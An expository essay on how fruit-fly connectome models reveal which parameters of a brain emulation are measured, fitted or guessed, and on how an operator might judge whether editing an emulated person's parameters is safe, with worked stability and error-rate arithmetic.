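The most complete brain models in late 2026 are of fruit flies. Researchers have full wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for several adult flies. The largest mouse connectome that Zanichelli and colleagues could report in 2025 covered a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. They also scored existing models of worms, fish, flies, mice and humans on ten scales, and no model did well on all ten. So nobody can yet edit an emulated person, but the fly models show which parameters an operator would know and which they would have to guess.

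### What the fly models measure, fit and guess

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 fly neurons. They took the number of synapses in each connection from a connectome, and used predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether that neuron excites or inhibits others. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, using values from earlier work on flies. For example, a signal always takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next neuron, however far it travels. They fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage. They chose 0.275 millivolts because, at that value, sugar-sensing neurons drove a motor neuron for the mouthparts at about 80% of its maximum rate.

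Shiu and colleagues were able to test 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming in real flies, and 91% were right. Excluding one large experiment lowers the figure to 84%. Most of the neurons in that experiment had no effect on the mouthparts, which made correct predictions easier.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of the brain controlling a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the published brain code was based on Shiu and colleagues' model, and that Eon had not released the code connecting the brain to the body. Eon describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the brain scan didn't include the rest of the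 body, so the system uses brain signals to trigger movement patterns supplied by the body model. The brain's connections also never change, so the fly can't form long-term memories.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after Eon's announcement, a preprint showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a fly's body. If training can make such a network produce fly-like walking, that behavior is poor evidence that a model has the right brain parameters. A newer connectome includes the fly's nerve cord, which carries signals to and from the body. But Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says that getting from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

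In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues fitted many more parameters. Their model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits has 734, mainly the strengths of synapses between cell types. They trained it to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies, and repeated the training to get 50 models with the same wiring.

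The models did not all reach the same solution. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in one group of models, whose average error on the task was 5.297. In another group it responded to downward motion, and the error was only 0.4% higher. In a third it had no preferred direction, and the error was 1.1% higher. Someone who judged the models only by their error would hardly notice that an important cell preferred the wrong direction. The error stayed low because Lappalainen and colleagues trained each model together with its own decoder, a separate network that interpreted the model's output. In an existing brain, however, the neurons that receive T4c's signals have developed to use a cell that prefers upward motion.

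In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this ambiguity by training one artificial network to imitate another that stood in for the brain. The two networks had the same connections, but the training had to find the properties of individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. A preprint on the same theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, concludes that a connectome often leaves a network's activity undetermined, even for networks that perform a specific task. Recording a few neurons made the activity much easier to determine. The number needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network.

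Even a model with the right activity may have the wrong parameters. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes ten models trained without realistic limits on synaptic strength. They matched recorded firing rates about as well as models with those limits (similarity scores of 0.70 and 0.73), but had different rules for which neurons connected strongly. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* found similar degeneracy in one part of the hippocampus, where 47 working models had widely varying synaptic strengths.

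Evolutionary arguments concern the value a trait has in the animal, which may differ from the value in an emulation. In Shiu and colleagues' model, a neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above its resting level. Doubling both this threshold and the effect of every synapse would leave every spike unchanged, so the operator can't tell from the model's behaviour which pair of values is right. Even if a biologist proved that real synapses are weaker than they would be if energy were unlimited, the operator would have no reason to raise the model's value of 0.275 millivolts per synapse, which might already be too high. Before using an evolutionary argument, the operator needs to know whether the emulation's value was measured, fitted or guessed.

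### Safe in what respect?

An edit is safe for task performance if the emulation does a stated set of tasks at least as well as before, or worse by no more than an agreed margin. It is safe for stability if the brain's activity neither dies out nor runs out of control in any state the emulation is likely to enter. It is safe for character and values if the emulated person keeps the same temperament, attachments and aims.

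Evolutionary arguments are most useful for task performance, as long as the task resembles something that helped our ancestors survive or have children. Selection probably favoured people who recognised faces well, but it could not have acted on how well people read spreadsheets, so we can infer less about that skill from how the visual system evolved.

They are less useful for stability. Consider a group of neurons that excite each other, with total activity x, an outside signal s and a feedback strength w:

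dx/dt = −x + wx + s

If w is below 1, the activity settles at s/(1 − w). The group amplifies the signal ten times at w = 0.9 and 20 times at w = 0.95. At w = 1 or above, the activity never settles. Raising w from 0.9 by 5% would therefore roughly double the amplification, and raising it by 12% would take w above 1 and cause something like a seizure.

Our ancestors' brains mostly didn't have seizures, so selection must have kept w below 1, but this doesn't show how far below. If amplifying weak signals was useful, the brain may be close to the limit. Calculating the limit directly would be better than inferring it from evolution. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that simulations alone often don't reveal why a network's activity is stable. They used a simplified version of the network's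 equations, and an operator could do the same before making an edit.

Character and values are the hardest case. Bold people and cautious people both have children, so an edit that turned one into the other might not have changed our ancestors' fitness, and it might not change test scores either. If we checked only for lost fitness, we would therefore approve an edit that left a different person in the emulation. Evolution can still provide warnings. We have reason to expect a change in character if a parameter affects fear, pain or attachment to other people, and guppies bred for larger brains had more proactive personalities. But a parameter without such a warning may still be unsafe to change.

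Zanichelli and colleagues include personality in their scales, which range from a model with no personality traits to one with a complete profile, but they leave it to others to work out how to preserve a personality. Asking the edited person isn't enough, because an edit that changes someone's values may also make them approve of the change. It would be better for the original person to decide beforehand which changes would be unacceptable, and for someone else to check whether the edit caused any of them.

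### A correct verdict and a harmful change

Even for task performance, a compromise can be unsafe to change if another parameter depends on it, so the operator needs a way to find such links. Suppose that performance depends on two parameters, a and b, and equals

−(a − 10)² − 2(a − b)²

The first part is best when a is 10, and the second is best when b equals a. In tissue, a also carries a biological penalty of a². Selection maximises performance minus this penalty, which gives a = b = 5. Without the penalty, both would be 10, so the present value of a is a compromise.

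| a | b | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −25 |
| 10 | 5 | −50 |
| 6 | 5 | −18 |
| 5 | 6 | −27 |
| 6 | 6 | −16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

If an operator removes the cost and moves *a* straight to 10, the emulation performs twice as badly. A small step is safer, because moving *a* alone improves performance anywhere between 5 and about 8.3, with the best result at about 6.7.

The second parameter, b, is easier to misjudge. Its value is a consequence of the compromise in a, and it has to double before the emulation can perform at its best. But b carries no penalty of its own, and if a stays at 5, any change to b makes performance worse. Someone who tested b by itself would conclude that it was already at its functional optimum and should stay there.

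The table also shows how to find the link. Raising a by 1 adds 7 to performance, and raising b by 1 subtracts 2. If the parameters were unrelated, raising both would add 5, but it adds 9. The extra 4 comes from keeping them matched. An operator who found the link could raise a to its best value for the current b, raise b to match, and repeat. Each round would close a third of the remaining distance to 10.

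Finding every link this way would take a lot of work. Lappalainen and colleagues' model has 734 fitted parameters, which form about 269,000 pairs, and some links involve three or more parameters. Biological data can narrow the search. For example, if two conductances keep a fixed ratio in healthy animals, the operator should test them together first.

An overall score can be misleading, as Shiu and colleagues' robustness tests show. When they reduced the effect of every synapse by 30% and raised the sensory input to compensate, the model's accuracy fell only from 91% to 85%, but water-sensing neurons became much worse at driving the motor neuron for the mouthparts. An operator who checked only overall accuracy might have approved an edit that left the fly unlikely to drink.

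Weakening every synapse by the same proportion also preserves their relative strengths. When Shiu and colleagues instead shuffled the strengths among the connections, sugar activated the motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the correct strengths. Shuffling keeps the average and range of the strengths the same, so the result shows that the model depends on which connections are strong and which are weak. It doesn't show how much any single synapse matters, because shuffling is a far more drastic change than a 30% reduction.

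### How many cleared parameters would be safe?

Nobody knows how often researchers using evolutionary methods would wrongly judge a parameter safe to change, and we can't calculate an error rate from the revised verdicts on the retina and the nerve impulse. The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose an emulation has 100 parameters, of which 30 are safe to change and 70 are not. A method that classifies 80% of each group correctly would label 24 of the safe parameters as safe, but also 14 of the unsafe ones. Of the 38 parameters labeled safe, 14 (37%) would be harmful to change.

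Even if the method cleared all 30 safe parameters, the proportion of cleared parameters that are safe would rise only to 68%. Clearing 5% of the unsafe ones instead of 20% would raise it to 87%. The proportion also depends heavily on how many parameters are safe in the first place. If only ten were, the original method would clear eight safe ones and 18 unsafe ones, and the proportion would be 31%.

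Using two methods could help a lot. If an optimality model and a comparison across species each had the original error rates and made mistakes independently, 87% of the parameters that passed both would be safe. But their mistakes may not be independent, because methods that share an assumption will tend to be wrong in the same cases. The overestimate of the energy used by nerve impulses, for example, affected several energy budgets at once.

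The risk of error also grows with each change. If an operator makes ten independent changes and each is 95% likely to be safe, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each were only 63% likely to be safe, that chance would be about 1%. To be 95% sure that all ten are safe, the operator would need to be 99.5% sure of each. Lappalainen and colleagues' model has 734 parameters, so even with 99.9% confidence in each, the chance that changing all of them was safe would be less than even.

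This calculation assumes that one change doesn't affect the safety of another. In the example of a and b, moving either one alone to 10 is harmful, but moving both is ideal. Two edits that are safe separately could also be dangerous together, such as two increases in feedback that each bring w closer to 1. An operator who approves edits one at a time therefore also has to test them together.

### Testing a copy

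An operator could start two copies of the emulation from the same saved state, give them the same experiences and change a parameter in only one. Unless the model includes random events, any difference between the copies would come from that change, so the test would directly measure how much the emulation currently depends on the parameter. Biologists can't do this with animals, because even clones grow slightly different brains.

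Researchers already run small tests of this kind on the fly model. Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons in the model one at a time to predict whether a fly would still respond to sugar or water, then compared the results with real flies. Of the six neurons that were important for drinking in the model, five reduced drinking responses when silenced in real flies. Of five neurons that were unimportant in the model, one was needed in real flies.

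The model did less well on sugar. Earlier experiments had identified five cell types that flies need to start feeding on sugar, but in the model, only three of them reduced the motor neuron's activity by more than 20% when silenced. An operator using that threshold would have concluded that the emulation didn't need the other two. There are too few cases here to estimate an error rate, but they show that a direct test can also make a harmful edit look safe.

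Some of the errors come from what the model leaves out. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. Removing it from the model may then have no effect, even if the living brain needs it. The model also omits neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act over long distances. Shiu and colleagues found evidence that one of the misclassified neurons depends on them. The review *Connectomes* describes a simulation like this as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state". Testing an edit in such a simulation reveals little about how it would affect a brain that was tired, frightened or learning.

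Whether an edit looks safe can also depend on the strength of the test signal. Silencing a neuron usually had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, probably because a strong signal can reach the motor neuron by other routes. If the operator tested an edit only with strong signals, the same redundancy could hide the damage.

If an edit causes a failure in 1% of situations, an operator who tests it in 100 random situations still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The operator would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Even 300 trials may not be enough if the failures occur mostly in situations the operator didn't think to include, such as grief or a high fever.

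Short tests also miss slow changes. If an edit made certain connections strengthen by 0.1% a day, the effect would be unnoticeable after one day, but after a year those connections would be 44% stronger. Shiu and colleagues' simulations each covered one second, and they reported that each simulated second took about five minutes to compute. At that speed, simulating a day would take about 300 days on one processor thread. Faster hardware would shorten this, but the model's connections never change, so a longer run still wouldn't show any effect on memory.

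Longer tests on a human emulation also raise a welfare question. Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious, in reply to online worries that people were torturing a simulated fly. Such worries would be much harder to dismiss for a human emulation. If it reproduced the causes of a person's behaviour, it would remember that person's life, have the same preferences, and say that it was in pain for the same reasons the person would. If the emulated person deserves protection, so does the copy. The person might have agreed to the experiment before the copy existed, but the copy could change its mind after its brain was edited.

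The most informative tests would probably also be the hardest to justify. A copy would need to live for months or years, with relationships and something at stake, before operators could tell whether an edit had changed the person's character. Testing 20 edits for a year each would take 20 years of somebody's life. The operator would then have to keep each copy running, pause it or delete it, and a copy might object to being paused or deleted. Operators could avoid some of this by testing isolated circuits or emulated animals first, though tests on isolated circuits couldn't show whether an edit changes character.

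Evolutionary inference doesn't put any copy at risk, and it can reduce the number of harmful edits tested on copies. In the invented example, an operator who tested all 100 parameters would give copies 70 harmful edits. Testing only the 38 that the evolutionary method had cleared would reduce that number to 14. Suppose the direct test passes 95% of safe edits and 10% of harmful ones. Used alone, it would produce a list of edits that was 80% safe. Used after the evolutionary screening, it would produce a list that was 94% safe, if the two methods made independent mistakes. However, the screening would also exclude six safe edits.

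Operators can also use evolutionary evidence to decide what to test. For example, sleep probably does more than save energy, so an operator who shortens an emulation's sleep should check its alertness the next day and its memory and mood over a longer period.

### Changing an emulation in stages

A cautious operator could rank possible edits by the evidence for them, make each change in small steps, adjust linked parameters together, and keep an unedited copy.

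Edits rank highest if it can be proved from the emulation's own equations that they can't affect behaviour. Next come edits that have passed long tests on a copy and have a plausible evolutionary explanation. An evolutionary explanation alone justifies testing an edit, but not making it. Within each group, the operator should prefer parameters whose current values come from measurements, because the effect of changing a guessed value is hard to predict.

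Small steps limit the damage when the operator has overlooked a link. They don't always lead to the best result, since an emulation can get stuck at a local optimum just as a species can. They can also hide a gradual change in character. Suppose each step shifts a personality trait by a tenth of a standard deviation and the tests detect only shifts of three tenths or more. If the operator compares each version only with the one before, 20 steps could move the trait by two standard deviations undetected. The operator should therefore compare every version with the original.

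Keeping the original makes this comparison possible and lets the operator restore it later. But if the edited person has been living for a year, restoring the original discards that year, along with any friendships or skills gained in it. The edited person may also have a view about being replaced. The saved original therefore protects people less the longer the edited version has been living, which is a reason to do the long tests before the edit.

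These are possible starting points for four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Evidence that it is safe | What has to change with it | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything faster | The equations, because all internal timings keep the same proportions | The speed of the body and surroundings | Double the speed of the emulation and of a simulated world together |
| Move neurons | The equations, if every connection and delay stays the same | Any process that depends on distance | Move one region and check that every spike is unchanged |
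| Change one conductance | Weak, since conductances that vary between healthy animals may vary together | Opposing currents and whatever regulates them | A change of a few per cent on a copy, tested in several states |
| Add neurons | A modest link between brain size and ability, but almost nothing on large increases | New connections and the strength of old ones | A small addition to one region of a copy, followed by long tests |

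Running everything faster is the safest of these changes for the brain itself. In Shiu and colleagues' model, a neuron's voltage decays over 20 milliseconds and a synapse's effect over 5, a signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to act, and a neuron can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. If the operator halves all four times and the input also arrives twice as fast, the model produces the same spikes in half the time. Halving only the signal delay would change more than the speed, because signals would arrive early relative to everything else. Showing that the uniform change is safe requires no evolutionary argument, and no such argument would make halving the delay alone safe.

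Whether a change is safe also depends on the emulation's surroundings. An emulation running ten times faster than the people it talks to would experience a half-hour phone call as lasting five hours. Even with its brain working perfectly, it might be very lonely, which could change its character over time.

Changing a single conductance deserves more caution, even though it looks like a much smaller edit. The evolutionary evidence about individual conductances is weak, because genetic drift is a plausible alternative to selection as an explanation for their values. The emulation's value may also be one of many that fit the recordings, so an increase that would be harmless in the living neuron might be harmful in the model.

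Adding neurons is the edit with the best evolutionary case, since energy needs and the constraints of birth plausibly did limit the size of the brain. But the original brain offers the least guidance for this edit, because the new neurons have no connections to copy. In the feedback example, suppose an operator adds 10% more neurons to a group and connects them in the same way as the old ones. Each neuron then receives 10% more excitation from the group, so w rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the group amplifies signals 100 times instead of ten. Weakening every connection in the group by about 9% would restore the original amplification. But those connections may hold some of what the person has learned, so weakening them could also change the person's memories.
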